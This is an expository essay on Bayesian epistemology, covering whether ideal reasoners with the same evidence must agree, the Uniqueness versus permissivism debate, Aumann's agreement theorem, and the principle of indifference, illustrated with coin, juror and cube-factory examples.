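# Whether rational agents with the same evidence would agree, and what makes a proposition evident

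## What it means for reasoners to share evidence and agree

Bayesian epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies how strongly a reasoner should believe a proposition, and how that strength should change as evidence comes in. Its core ideas go back to an essay on probability by Thomas Bayes, published in 1763. One of its questions is whether reasoners who have the same evidence and reason without fault would believe the same things to the same degree. Another is what makes a proposition evident, so that a reasoner may treat it as certain and revise other opinions in light of it. Disagreements between actual people are a poor guide to either question, because people forget, miscalculate and believe what suits them. Philosophers therefore tend to ask about idealised agents that have none of these failings. The extreme case is an imagined superintelligence with unlimited computing power.

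### Credences and how they change

A *credence* is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 (certainty that a proposition is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). A traveller with credence 0.8 that the train will be late is 80 per cent confident that it will be. Most Bayesians accept two norms for credences, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out. The first, probabilism, requires credences to obey the laws of probability. No credence is negative, the credences in mutually exclusive possibilities that together cover every case sum to 1, and the credence in a proposition is the sum of the credences in the possibilities where it is true. Credences that obey these laws are *coherent*. Someone with credence 0.75 in a proposition and 0.30 in its negation is incoherent. This person would pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the proposition is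 true and $30 for a bet that returns $100 if it is false. A bookmaker who sold them both bets would collect $105 and pay out $100 whatever happened.

The second norm concerns change. A reasoner's *prior* is the set of credences held before some evidence arrives, and the *posterior* is the set held after updating on it. A reasoner who learns E, and learns nothing else, should *conditionalise* on E, which means replacing the old credence in any hypothesis H by the old credence in H given E:

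> new Cr(H) = Cr(H | E) = Cr(H and E) / Cr(E), provided that Cr(E) is greater than 0.

Conditionalising on E takes two steps. The reasoner sets their credence in every possibility that E rules out to 0, then multiplies the remaining credences by a common factor so that they sum to 1 again. The ratio between the credences in any two remaining possibilities doesn't change, so someone who thought one of them twice as likely as the other still does. E ends with credence 1, and no later conditionalising can lower it.

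The words "learns nothing else" matter because the *total evidence* counts, which is the conjunction of everything a reasoner has as evidence at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence* (2006) gives the example of a man who says that his name is Fritz. His statement is normally good evidence that his name is Fritz, but it is weak evidence for someone who has also learned that he is a pathological liar.

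The second norm implies that two agents who conditionalise from the same prior on the same total evidence have the same posterior. As Meacham (2013) points out in *Impermissive Bayesianism*, an agent who conditionalises gets each set of credences from the previous set and the new evidence, all the way back to the credences the agent had before any evidence. That initial prior and the evidence since then therefore fix the agent's current credences. If two agents disagree, they must differ in their priors, their evidence or how they update.

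Economists often rule out one of these sources by assuming the Harsanyi doctrine, named after the game theorist John Harsanyi. It holds that all people would assign the same probabilities if they had no information. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* explains that every difference of opinion should then trace back to a difference in the information people have received.

### A coin and two priors

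Suppose that a coin is either fair or biased, and that if it is biased it has a chance of 0.8 of landing heads on each toss. Ana gives the biased hypothesis a credence of 0.5 and Ben gives it 0.1. They watch the same three tosses, and all three land heads. The chance of that is 0.8³ = 0.512 if the coin is biased and 0.5³ = 0.125 if it is fair. Bayes' theorem, which follows from the formula above, then gives the posteriors:

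> Ana: (0.5 × 0.512) / (0.5 × 0.512 + 0.5 × 0.125) = 0.256 / 0.3185 ≈ 0.80
>
> Ben: (0.1 × 0.512) / (0.1 × 0.512 + 0.9 × 0.125) = 0.0512 / 0.1637 ≈ 0.31

The three heads multiplied both Ana's and Ben's odds that the coin is biased by 0.512/0.125, or about 4.1, whatever those odds were before. But Ana now thinks the coin is probably biased, and Ben thinks it probably isn't. They would also bet differently on the next toss, because Ana gives it a 0.74 chance of heads and Ben gives it 0.59. Neither has miscalculated, so if either is at fault, the mistake is in the probability they started with.

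The other two sources can produce gaps that look like this one. If both start at 0.5 and Ben looks away during the third toss, he ends at 0.72 and Ana at 0.80 because they have different evidence. If he instead watches all three tosses but stays at 0.5, the gap comes from his failure to update. You can't tell from the numbers alone which has happened, and in real cases it can be hard to find out. Koplik spots are a reliable sign of measles. If two people examine a patient who has them and only one knows about the connection, they will disagree about the diagnosis because that person has an extra piece of evidence, though it may look as if they weigh the same evidence differently. The dispute should end once the other learns of the connection.

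### What idealisation removes

An *idealised superintelligent agent* is a reasoner with coherent credences, no logical mistakes and no computational limits. It is certain of every logical truth, because a logical truth holds in every possibility and coherence therefore gives it credence 1. But it need not know how a coin landed. Christensen (2007) writes in *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?* that rationality is a matter of reacting correctly to the evidence one has, and does not seem to require having all the evidence.

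No human meets this standard, and critics have asked why rules for imaginary beings should matter to anyone else. Christensen answers that ordinary judgements of rationality already rate people on scales whose far ends no one can reach. Everyone is prone to some wishful thinking, but having less of it makes a person more rational, just as a more efficient car is better, other things being equal, even though perfect efficiency is impossible. Carr, in *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, compares the method to the use of frictionless planes in physics, which lets researchers set complications aside and study one thing. Carr adds that the ideal norms are genuine norms, not approximations to something else, and that getting closer to the ideal may not always be an improvement.

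Idealising the agents rules out faulty updating, so any disagreement between two of them must come from their priors or their evidence.

Coherence does not determine an agent's prior. It does not even require that seeing a hundred ravens, all black, raise an agent's confidence that the next one is black, though most people would say it should. Suppose an agent starts with credence 0.5 that the hundred-and-first raven will be black, 0.01 that all hundred and one will be black, and 0.03 that the first hundred will be black and the next one not. These credences are coherent. After a hundred black ravens, the agent's credence that the next is black is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.03), or 0.25, which is half what it was, and more computing power would speed up the calculation without changing the result.

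Philosophers call the search for norms that would rule out such starting points *the problem of the priors*, and they have not settled it. Lin (2025), in *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?*, proposes first finding norms for the posteriors and then asking which priors would lead to them. The same problem arises in writing on superintelligence. According to the forum essay *Introspective Bayes*, the "optimal Bayesian agent" that Nick Bostrom described in 2014 begins with a prior over possible worlds, so the prior is part of the agent's specification, not a product of its intelligence.

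Idealisation also does not settle what counts as evidence, because the formula takes E as an input. An agent that can instantly work out every consequence of "the third toss landed heads" is no more entitled than a slow one to treat that proposition as evidence.

Christensen argues that ideally rational agents are probably not coherent. Suppose a logician proves a theorem, checks the proof several times, and then hears from a trusted colleague that someone has been slipping a drug into people's coffee. The drug causes reasoning errors in 99 per cent of those who take it, and they don't notice. Coherence requires certainty in the theorem, since it is a logical truth. Yet it seems irrational for the logician to stay certain, even if the proof is correct and the logician belongs to the immune 1 per cent. Christensen thinks the point holds in a weaker form for a thinker who has never made a mistake,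 because a clean record doesn't prove that mistakes are impossible. Other philosophers dispute his conclusion and hold that ideally rational agents are coherent. Their view is stipulated in the definition of an idealised agent above, and is also built into the results about agreement that assume coherent agents.

### Three kinds of agreement

After their three shared tosses, Ana and Ben have the same evidence but assign different probabilities, 0.80 and 0.31. According to *Uniqueness*, a body of total evidence permits only one rational attitude to any proposition. If so, at least one of their probabilities must be irrational. *Permissivists*, who deny Uniqueness, can hold that both are rational.

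Agents with different evidence can sometimes reach agreement by learning each other's opinions. Suppose that Ana and Ben both start at 0.5, that each knows this about the other, and that each privately watches three separate tosses of the coin. They may announce their credences but not describe what they saw. An agent who saw zero, one, two or three heads will announce 0.06, 0.20, 0.51 or 0.80 respectively, so each can work out how many heads the other saw and conditionalise on that as well. If Ana saw three heads and Ben two, both will move to 0.81. This works because they know that they share a prior. Otherwise, Ana could not tell whether a low number from Ben came from an unlucky run of tosses or a sceptical prior. A theorem by the game theorist Robert Aumann shows that agents with a common prior cannot have different credences if those credences are common knowledge, meaning that everyone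 knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on.

Agents with different priors can still come to agree in the long run. If Ana and Ben start with priors of 0.5 and 0.1 and both see the coin land heads ten times, Ana reaches 0.99 and Ben 0.92, and the gap keeps closing with each further head. *Essays on Learning and Induction* gives the general result that if two Bayesian agents assign probability zero to the same events, both are certain that their posteriors will merge as shared information accumulates. This offers some reassurance to anyone troubled by differences in priors, but it doesn't establish who was right after three tosses, and the agents may have to bet on the fourth before their posteriors merge.

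### What "the same evidence" means

The answers to all three questions depend on what counts as evidence. Two agents will hardly ever have exactly the same total evidence, because each has evidence about itself that the other lacks. In *Evidential Probabilities and Credences*, Eder reconstructs an argument by the philosopher Timothy Williamson that shows how much this can matter. Suppose that *a* is a complicated logical truth, and that human evidence makes *b* very probable, where *b* is the proposition that nobody has high credence in *a*. Since *a* is a logical truth, "*a* and *b*" is logically equivalent to *b*, and an ideal agent gives equivalent propositions the same credence. An ideal agent with exactly the human evidence would therefore be confident that *a* is true and that nobody is confident of *a*, which is self-defeating. Williamson concludes that a perfectly rational being with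 our evidence is impossible, since its evidence about its own states would differ from ours. Eder, replying on behalf of Bayesians, leaves out the ideal agent and speaks instead of the credences that someone with that evidence ought to have.

A looser standard serves better for most purposes. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly counts two people as having been exposed to the same evidence and arguments when no relevant consideration is available to one but not the other. This still leaves open what makes a consideration available, and philosophers have given very different accounts. Some identify a person's evidence with experiences or other mental states, some with the propositions the person knows, and some with whatever the person is certain of.

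These accounts can differ on whether two people share their evidence. Suppose Ana and Ben both start at 0.5 and follow the tosses on separate screens. Just before the third toss, Ben's screen freezes on a picture of heads. The third toss does land heads, so they have had matching experiences and formed the same true beliefs. If evidence consists of experiences, they have the same evidence and should both be at 0.80. If it consists of knowledge, only Ana's evidence includes the third head, because Ben would have believed the coin landed heads even if it had landed tails. At most he knows that his screen showed heads, and if he allows that screens sometimes fail, he should end a little below her.

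If a person's evidence is whatever that person is certain of, then a historian and a Holocaust denier have different evidence, and a sufficiently consistent denier may be responding perfectly well to his own. Williamson, in a chapter for *The Routledge Handbook of Evidence*, treats this as a reason to reject theories that define evidence this way. He argues that most of the relevant evidence is public and that the deniers' claim is not very probable even on the evidence they have, so their mistake is reasoning badly from evidence.

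## Whether a body of evidence permits only one rational credence

On most accounts of evidence, two people can have the same evidence and still disagree about what it supports. Schultheis (2016), in *Living on the Edge*, describes two jurors in a murder trial, Matt and Abby, who go through the same evidence separately. Matt becomes confident that the defendant, Jones, is innocent, and Abby becomes confident that he is guilty. When they meet, they learn that one of them is confident in a falsehood. Uniqueness implies that they also learn that at least one of them has responded imperfectly to the evidence, and permissivists deny this.

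### Versions of Uniqueness

Richard Feldman and Roger White brought the thesis into current debate in the 2000s. Titelbaum and Kopec point out in *Plausible Permissivism* that Feldman's version allows at most one rational attitude to a proposition on a given body of evidence, while White's requires exactly one. The difference matters only if some evidence leaves a person with no rational attitude to take. Greco and Hedden suggest in *Uniqueness and Metaepistemology* that this might happen to someone whose evidence includes the proposition that most of their own credences are irrational. The main arguments on both sides leave such cases aside.

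A person can believe a proposition, disbelieve it or suspend judgement, and Uniqueness about outright belief allows at most one of these attitudes. Uniqueness about credences is a much stronger requirement, since it allows at most one number between 0 and 1. The evidence might require every juror to suspend judgement about Jones and yet permit any credence from 0.4 to 0.6.

The thesis can also apply within one person or between persons:

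Within one person, the claim is that for any body of evidence and any proposition, that person can rationally take at most one attitude. Between persons, the claim is that there is at most one attitude that anyone with that evidence can rationally take.

The version of Uniqueness within one person allows Ana's 0.80 and Ben's 0.31 to each be the only rational credence for the person who holds it, but the version between persons rules this out. White later clarified that he meant the version between persons, which is also what "Uniqueness" refers to when used on its own.

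Someone can accept that evidence supports a single credence and still deny Uniqueness. If the evidence supports exactly 0.7, a person who arrives at 0.68 might still count as rational, because nobody can judge support that finely. Titelbaum and Kopec deny Uniqueness for a deeper reason. They think that when evidence neither entails nor refutes a hypothesis, there is often no fact about how well it supports the hypothesis until somebody specifies a prior or some other standard for assessing evidence. On this view, the claim that three heads show a coin is probably biased is incomplete without such a standard, much as "the station is on the left" is incomplete until we know which way the speaker is facing.

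"Rational" has to mean more than "coherent" in this debate. Ana and Ben are both coherent, so if coherence were enough, Uniqueness would be plainly false. Greco and Hedden suggest asking instead whether there is always one most reasonable attitude to take given the evidence.

Permissivists disagree about how much to permit. Extreme subjective Bayesians accept every coherent prior, so when the evidence doesn't logically settle a hypothesis, some prior they accept will lead to any given credence strictly between 0 and 1. Patrick Suppes objected with the example of a man who has bought grapes at the same shop fifteen times, has never got rotten ones, and knows nothing else relevant. Suppes thought it unreasonable for the man to give a probability of 2/3 to getting rotten grapes next time, though he admitted that he couldn't say which probability was best. Moderate permissivists agree with him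 and exclude such priors. Titelbaum and Kopec point out that excluding the absurd priors is far from excluding all but one.

Titelbaum leans towards the extreme view. He argues that any relation of support that goes beyond logic must favour some predicates, such as "green", over artificial rivals that fit the same observations. Agents can't learn from experience which predicates to favour, because they would already need to know this to tell what their experience supports. They would have to know it independently of experience or not know it at all, and he finds both options harder to accept than permissivism.

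### Jurors, palaeontologists and imprecise credences

Permissivism fits ordinary opinion. Greco and Hedden, who defend Uniqueness, quote Gideon Rosen's remark that a divided jury doesn't show that anyone is being unreasonable. Palaeontologists disagree about what killed the dinosaurs, and it would be odd to conclude that most of them are irrational. Permissivists can also explain how such disagreements could be faultless. Good reasoners want hypotheses that are simple and explain a lot, but sometimes the simplest hypothesis isn't the one that explains the most. If there is no single correct way to weigh these virtues against each other, Matt may give more weight to simplicity than Abby does, and they will reach different verdicts from the same file.

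Defenders of Uniqueness can reply that real jurors and palaeontologists never share their total evidence, because each has a lifetime of experience with witnesses, or with rocks, that the others don't share. They can add that a person may be as rational as anyone could expect and still fall short of the ideal. I think these replies show that real cases can't decide the matter, since nobody can find two jurors who have exactly the same evidence and make no mistakes. But the replies don't support Uniqueness either. If we stipulate that Matt and Abby are ideal agents with the same evidence, we can no longer appeal to the ordinary judgement that reasonable people can differ, because that judgement was about real people. We are then left with the question about the competing virtues.

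One answer to it is that there is a single correct way of weighing them, but it is indeterminate which way that is. It would then be indeterminate whether Matt is irrational, which doesn't mean that he is determinately rational. Another answer is that the evidence calls for an *imprecise credence* rather than a single number. An imprecise credence is a state of opinion represented by a set of probability functions, and someone in that state might have no more definite opinion about a proposition than "between 0.3 and 0.7".

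This view is easily confused with permissivism because both start from a set of acceptable probability functions. Suppose that the acceptable priors for the biased coin run from 0.1 to 0.5. After three heads, the posteriors run from 0.31 to 0.80. A permissivist holds that Ana and Ben may each pick a number in that range. A defender of Uniqueness who favours imprecise credences holds that the only rational response is to adopt the entire range, so Ana and Ben are both too precise. The two views also differ in practice. If someone offers a ticket for $50 that pays $100 if the coin is biased, Ana will want to buy it and Ben will want to sell it, while an agent in the imprecise state has no settled opinion on whether the price is good.

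Philosophers disagree about whether this helps. According to Greco and Hedden, James Joyce endorses the move and Thomas Kelly opposes it. It does account for the pull of the competing virtues without allowing disagreement. But its defenders have to explain why the set of priors runs from 0.1 to 0.5 and not from 0.05 to 0.6. If more than one set is rationally permissible, then permissivism is true of sets of priors.

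### Whether a permitted belief would be arbitrary

White's best-known objection, from a 2005 paper that Titelbaum and Kopec quote at length, compares a permitted belief with one that comes from a pill. It has four steps:

1. If the evidence permits believing P and also permits believing not-P, then the evidence doesn't determine which of them a rational person ends up believing.
2. Something else determines it, and this other factor has no bearing on whether P is true.
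3. A belief that depends on such a factor is no more likely to be true than a belief from a pill that induces one of the two at random.
4. So someone who wants the truth about P gains nothing by weighing the evidence carefully, and might as well take the pill.

White finds the conclusion absurd and infers that evidence never permits both beliefs. He makes the same point with a story about a prospective graduate student who has all the evidence about P but doesn't know what to make of it. At MIT she would learn standards of reasoning that lead from this evidence to P, and at Berkeley she would learn standards that lead to not-P. If both sets of standards are rational, she might as well choose a school, and with it her opinion about P, by which weather she prefers. The story is less far-fetched than White supposed, because G. A. Cohen reported that philosophers of his generation took different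 views of the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths depending on whether they had studied at Harvard or Oxford.

A permissivist can agree that the student should suspend judgement, because the student knows what both universities teach, and that knowledge is extra evidence. It doesn't follow that two people who have each learned one set of standards, and know nothing of the other, must suspend judgement too. But on its own, this reply defends only disagreements in which the parties don't know that rationality permits the other view, and most permissivists want to defend more than that.

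Titelbaum and Kopec also question why arbitrary influences on belief should be a problem. Chance decides what evidence people get, and nobody thinks this makes their beliefs irrational. They imagine a student choosing between two colleges, one of which will show her only facts that favour the theory of evolution and the other only facts that count against it. Whichever she attends, an arbitrary choice will have shaped her beliefs. White answers that evidence usually leads to the truth, so luck in getting it does little harm. In a permissive case, by contrast, he would expect opinions to split about evenly and half of them to be wrong. Titelbaum and Kopec reply that whatever makes it plausible that most evidence isn't misleading, at least about everyday matters, makes it equally plausible that most people's standards aren't misleading. Evolution may be responsible for both. The human visual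 system, for instance, seems to work on the assumption that light comes from above, which is usually true.

They support this with an example called the Reasoning Room. Ten people with the same evidence judge a series of hypotheses, each reasoning in their own way. Each time, nine reach the right conclusion and one reaches the opposite. Nobody can predict who will be wrong, but in the long run each person is wrong 10 per cent of the time. Someone in the room who follows their own reasoning therefore has a 90 per cent chance of being right, even if they came to reason that way by chance. Taking the pill would give them only a 50 per cent chance. So step 3 of White's argument fails, because a method chosen arbitrarily from a set of reliable ones is still reliable. Climate forecasting is a similar case in real life, since different groups apply different techniques to roughly the same data.

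The example is less decisive on whether two people in the room who disagree are both rational. A defender of Uniqueness can say that they have different evidence, because each person's evidence includes the outcome of their own reasoning. Titelbaum and Kopec object that if the shared evidence supports not-H and someone wrongly judges that it supports H, this reply turns the mistaken judgement into new evidence that makes it rational to believe H. Scientists with the same data would also no longer have to agree, since each could count their own thoughts about the data as further evidence, and agreement among scientists is one of the things that draws people to Uniqueness. These objections have force. Still, the people in the room know their track records, and a record of being right nine times in ten is a good reason to trust a verdict, just as it would be for a thermometer. The example would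 be stronger if the people in the room didn't know their track records.

White has another version of the worry, about switching. Suppose that Ana starts with credence 0.5 that the coin is biased and the more sceptical Ben starts at about 0.38, both rationally. When the coin lands heads, Ben moves up to 0.5, and Ana ought to move to about 0.62. But 0.5 is then a rational credence for someone who has seen one head, since Ben holds it, so it is unclear why Ana shouldn't ignore the toss and stay at 0.5.

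Permissivists answer that Ana's own prior commits her to 0.62. They accept Uniqueness within one person but deny it between people. Miriam Schoenfield explains why a person should honour that commitment by appealing to *epistemic standards*, a person's ways of getting from evidence to opinions. For a Bayesian, these amount to a prior. On her view, as Schultheis summarises it, many sets of standards are permissible, but a rational person expects the credences their own standards recommend to be more accurate than those any others recommend. One common measure of inaccuracy squares the distance between a credence and the truth value, which is 1 for a truth and 0 for a falsehood. In the coin example, after three heads, Ana expects an inaccuracy of 0.16 from her own credence of 0.80 and 0.40 from Ben's 0.31. Ben expects about 0.21 from his own credence and more than twice that from Ana's. So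 by their own standards, neither has any reason to switch, and neither sees the choice as arbitrary.

This answers the worry about switching, but I don't think it shows that either prior is good. On this measure, every coherent agent expects its own credences to be the most accurate, including the agent whose confidence that the next raven would be black fell after it saw a hundred black ones. So Schoenfield's permissivist needs a separate account of which standards are permissible.

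Feldman challenges permissivists with cases such as two detectives who work on the same case and reach different conclusions. He grants that they may have different starting points. But once they have discussed everything, each knows about the other's starting point and needs a reason to prefer their own. If one of them has such a reason, sharing it should persuade the other. Without one, keeping the starting point seems unjustified. Titelbaum and Kopec offer permissivists two answers. People may have reasons for their standards that aren't evidence, such as how much they care about believing truths compared with avoiding errors. Or they may need no reasons, because they use their standards to assess reasons. Feldman would reject both answers, since he holds that evidence alone determines what a person is justified in believing. But that premise is Uniqueness or something very close to it,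 so his challenge is unlikely to persuade anyone who doesn't already accept the premise.

### What judgements of rationality are for

Greco and Hedden try to break this deadlock by asking why people call beliefs rational. They suggest that one purpose is to pick out whom to believe. Calling someone's belief rational commits you to adopting it, unless you have relevant evidence that the other person lacks. This makes sense if Uniqueness is true, because a rational person with more evidence than you believes what you ought to believe given that evidence.

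If permissivism is true, deferring to experts you consider rational leads to problems. Two such experts with the same evidence may have credences of 0.3 and 0.7, and you can't adopt both. Even with a single expert, you may know that she cares more about simplicity than you do and that you would have reached a different conclusion from her evidence. It is then hard to see why you should adopt her opinion. Schoenfield proposes deferring only to experts who share your standards. Greco and Hedden object that the word "rational" then serves no purpose, because you treat rational people with other standards just as you treat irrational people.

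That seems too strong. Titelbaum and Kopec accept a link between rationality and deference but think that deferring can mean moving some way towards an opinion, without adopting it outright. In a version of the Reasoning Room with credences, each person's reasoning leads them to either 0.9 or 0.1. Suppose you are at 0.9 in H, and you ask one of the other nine at random, who turns out to be at 0.1. If H is true, the chance of picking the one dissenter was 1/9. If H is false, you are the dissenter, and whoever you picked was bound to disagree with you. Bayes' theorem gives

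> (1/9 × 0.9) / (1/9 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1) = 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5.

You should move to 0.5 without concluding that either of you had been irrational. If the person you asked had agreed with you, you should have become certain of H. In other cases, how far you should move depends on what you know about the other person's reliability, which can include a judgement that they are rational.

Uniqueness doesn't establish the simple rule by itself either. Greco and Hedden note that a probabilistic version of the rule can be proved if Uniqueness holds, but the proof assumes that rational agents are certain that they are rational and certain what the one rational prior is. It also assumes that evidence is transparent, meaning that one's evidence always settles what one's total evidence is.

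The other argument concerns planning. Even Robinson Crusoe, who has nobody to defer to, has to plan what to believe if he finds some berries. Greco and Hedden suggest that to judge a belief rational given certain evidence is to plan to hold it if you get that evidence. Now take a palaeontologist who thinks that an asteroid and volcanic eruptions together killed the dinosaurs, but who also thinks it rational to believe, on the same evidence, that the asteroid alone did. If judging a belief rational is planning to hold it, he has plans that he can't carry out together. Suppose instead that judging a belief rational only means not ruling it out. Then he can't plan to stick with his own theory, and most permissivists want to say that he can.

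He might plan to hold whichever belief fits the standards he has at the time. Greco and Hedden reply with a case about betting. You believe that one party will win an election, and in a week you will have to bet on the result. A pill would make you believe that the other party will win, without giving you any new evidence. You now expect that taking the pill would cost you money, so it would be foolish to be indifferent about taking it. A plan to go along with any change in your standards is foolish for the same reason.

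I think the case shows that permissivists should plan to keep their own standards. They needn't call everyone else's irrational, but they must give up the principle that judging a belief rational means planning to hold it. Greco and Hedden would say that the judgement then loses its point, but it still has at least one use. If the palaeontologist thinks a colleague's belief is rational, he has no reason to search her reasoning for a mistake and would do better to look for new evidence.

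One objection to both arguments is that they would also prove that only one set of preferences is rational, when surely one person may prefer chocolate and another vanilla. Greco and Hedden answer that beliefs have a common standard of correctness, truth, and preferences may not. People don't defer to someone else's taste in ice cream unless they know they share it. Greco and Hedden also doubt that differing preferences are as obviously rational as they seem, because two people who enjoyed the same tastes to exactly the same degree might well be irrational to choose differently.

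### Credences at the edge of a range

Schultheis's own argument accepts, for the sake of argument, that the evidence against Jones permits any credence from 0.3 to 0.7 that he is guilty. Matt has 0.3. He can't tell by reflection exactly where the permitted range begins, any more than he can tell the exact height of a distant tree by looking at it. So he should think that the lower limit is roughly 0.3 and might be a little higher or lower. To keep things simple, suppose that he takes three values seriously:

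| Lowest rational credence | Is 0.3 rational? | Is 0.4 rational? | Is 0.5 rational? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.3 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.4 | no | yes | yes |

Matt thinks that 0.4 is rational wherever the limit lies, but that 0.3 may not be. Schultheis says that 0.4 *dominates* 0.3, and holds that it is irrational to choose a risky option when you know of one that isn't risky. It follows that 0.3 isn't rational for Matt, which contradicts the assumption that the evidence permits it. The same reasoning applies to the edge of any such range.

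The argument doesn't apply to Uniqueness. If 0.5 is the only rational credence and Matt can tell only that the right number is near it, he is unsure about 0.5 but at least as unsure about every other credence, so moving would be no safer. Nor does the argument apply to extreme subjective Bayesians, who permit nearly every credence and so can be certain that their own is permitted. It therefore applies only to moderate permissivists, and only when the permitted range is wide enough for Matt to be sure that some credence in the middle is permitted. *Living on the Edge* prompted several replies. According to one of them, *Life on the edge* (2021), the conclusion is that either permissivism is false or at least the usual motivations for it are wrong.

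Matt might defend keeping his 0.3 by saying that he expects it to be the most accurate credence, which would extend Schoenfield's answer to White. Schultheis says that this defense works only while Matt has no doubt that his credence is rational. She imagines a basketball fan who is confident that her team will win the championship, and whose trusted friend tells her that she always overestimates her chances of getting what she wants. If the fan could reply that she still expects her own credence to be the most accurate, nobody could ever correct her.

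The best-developed reply is in Bradley's *Uniqueness and Modesty* (2020), even though Bradley himself leans towards Uniqueness. He points out that the argument needs Matt to be certain that the middle of the range is rational but uncertain about the edge, and he doubts that anyone should be in that position. If Matt should worry that he has misjudged the evidence, or that someone has drugged him without his noticing, then he shouldn't be certain that any particular credence is rational, even 0.5, and so no credence dominates another. But if he has good enough access to the principles of rationality to be certain about 0.5, he should be able to be certain about 0.3 as well.

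Bradley blocks the argument as Schultheis states it, though a weaker form may survive. A modest Matt can still think that 0.5 is more likely to be rational than 0.3. Schultheis also writes that if we expect one credence to be more rational than another, we should expect it to be more accurate and should prefer it. If Matt accepts this, he will still see reason to move from 0.3 towards 0.5, even without certainty. But the principle needs its own defence, because the credence most likely to be rational may not be the one that best takes account of all the possibilities.

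Schultheis concedes that her argument doesn't apply to an ideal agent that knows exactly which credences its evidence permits, because such an agent has no doubts about where the permitted range ends. She thinks this result is odd for permissivists, since it gives ideal agents many options and ordinary people few, while many permissivists defend their view as the one that makes allowances for human limits. Bradley answers that permissivism was always a thesis about how evidence bears on hypotheses, and so about ideal rationality. Permissivists who accept this answer should not argue from how hard it would be for a juror to arrive at a credence of exactly 0.6453.

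### Two ideal agents who learn that they differ

Suppose two agents are fully rational, have the same evidence, and know all this about each other, but then find out that their credences differ. Most permissivists have thought that neither agent has to change their credence. Levinstein (2015), in *Permissive Rationality and Sensitivity*, argues that this can't be right, even if permissivism is true.

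He asks what Alice must think of Bob if she plans in advance to ignore his opinion. Before the evidence arrives, she doesn't know what credence in p either of them will have. If hers turns out to be *x*, she will stay at *x* whatever Bob's is. By the laws of probability, once she takes her own credence into account, she must think Bob just as likely to have any given credence if p is true as if p is false. She therefore treats his opinion as a noisy copy of hers that adds no information about p. She can't also think that her opinion adds nothing to his. But Bob is as rational as she is and has the same evidence, so she has no grounds for treating the two opinions differently.

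Levinstein uses bets to show how strange this is. Suppose Alice and Bob both treat 500 propositions as independent, but Alice has credence 0.6 in each and Bob has 0.4. Alice will then be about 99.9996 per cent confident that more than half of them are true, and Bob only about 0.0002 per cent. Each should be willing to bet a fortune on their side, while admitting that taking the other side would have been just as rational.

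The argument shows that learning of the disagreement should usually lead both people to change their credences, but not that they must adopt the same one. It also doesn't refute permissivism. Finding out what the other thinks gives each of them new evidence, so their original credences may both have been rational on the evidence they had before.

Levinstein's second argument goes further. Suppose there is at least one possible agent, not itself rational, who ought to adopt any prior on learning that it is a rational one, after updating it on the evidence. This agent learns that the prior *r* is rational and then that another prior, *s*, is rational too. It ends up with the credences that *r* recommends, given that both are rational. If it had learned the same two facts in the opposite order, it would have ended up with the credences that *s* recommends. The order in which an agent learns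 things shouldn't matter, so

> *r*(p | E, and *r* and *s* are both rational) = *s*(p | E, and *r* and *s* are both rational).

Two agents with rational priors will therefore always agree once each takes into account that both priors are rational. On this argument, permissivism holds only among agents who don't know what rationality permits, and those are not the ideal agents philosophers had in mind.

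Permissivists can reject the assumption about the agent who defers. They might say that every irrational agent has some defect that some rational prior would correct, but that this doesn't mean every rational prior would be an improvement. Being rational then means avoiding certain faults. It also follows that "be rational, however you do it" may not be good advice for anyone, which many permissivists would find hard to accept.

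Levinstein suggests another way out, which is to treat an agent's attraction to a prior as evidence about that prior. Some weather forecasters do better than others with the same data, and some gamblers are good at picking horses, though neither can say how they do it. If Alice has reason to think that she is like them, her attraction to one rational prior rather than another is evidence about how accurate it is likely to be. But if she discovers that somebody programmed her with a rational prior picked at random, she has no reason to favour it over any other.

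This would let two rational agents know of each other's priors and still disagree, but only because they have different evidence, since Alice knows how she came by her prior and Bob knows how he came by his. Uniqueness allows people with different evidence to reach different conclusions. The hard case is when Alice and Bob tell each other everything, including where their priors came from and how well each has done in the past. Levinstein leaves open whether they could still disagree. A further argument starts from Aumann's theorem and is meant to turn the agreement of ideal agents into an objection to Uniqueness. It depends on how evidence is structured.

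If Uniqueness is true, then in the Bayesian picture there is one rational prior from which everyone's credences should follow. Defenders of Uniqueness could do most to settle the dispute by identifying that prior. Levinstein notes that philosophers and statisticians have proposed serious candidates, but that none has come close to general acceptance.

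## Whether ideal reasoners would start from the same prior

Meacham asks what credence an agent that has just come into existence, with no evidence, should have that there are several thousand chickens nearby. Any particular number, such as 0.7 or 0.1, looks hard to justify, but a defender of Uniqueness has to hold that exactly one response is correct. Philosophers, physicists and computer scientists have proposed rules that would determine the correct response for this and every other proposition.

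### Spreading credence evenly

The oldest proposal is the *principle of indifference*. An agent with no more reason to believe one possibility than another should give them equal credence. If you know only that a prize is behind one of three doors, you should give each door a credence of 1/3. The principle appeals to people who want to choose a prior without prejudging what the evidence will show.

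The philosopher Bas van Fraassen raised a problem for it with the example of a cube factory. The factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 centimetres, and you know nothing else about it. How confident should you be that the next cube has a side of at most 1 centimetre? The answer depends on the quantity over which you spread your credence:

| Quantity | Full range | Range if the side is at most 1 cm | Credence |
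|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a side | 0 to 2 cm | 0 to 1 cm | 1/2 |
| Area of a face | 0 to 4 cm² | 0 to 1 cm² | 1/4 |
| Volume | 0 to 8 cm³ | 0 to 1 cm³ | 1/8 |

These are three descriptions of the same cubes, so no coherent agent can have all three credences. Meacham argues that defenders of the principle have only bad options. If they require indifference over every quantity, their rule is inconsistent. If they let each agent pick a quantity, the rule permits almost any credence. If they insist on one quantity, such as length, they need a reason for choosing it, and there doesn't seem to be one.

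Roger White, who defends the principle, replies that the mistake lies in judging the possibilities to be on a par, not in the principle. Suppose you have no more reason to think that the side is at most 1 centimetre than that it is longer, or vice versa. Suppose you also have no more reason to favour any one of the four bands of area (0 to 1, 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 4 square centimetres) over another. A side of at most 1 centimetre puts the cube in the lowest band, and a longer side puts it in one of the upper three. So you have no more reason to believe that the cube is in one of the upper three bands than that it is in the second band. That is absurd, so at least one of the two judgements is wrong.

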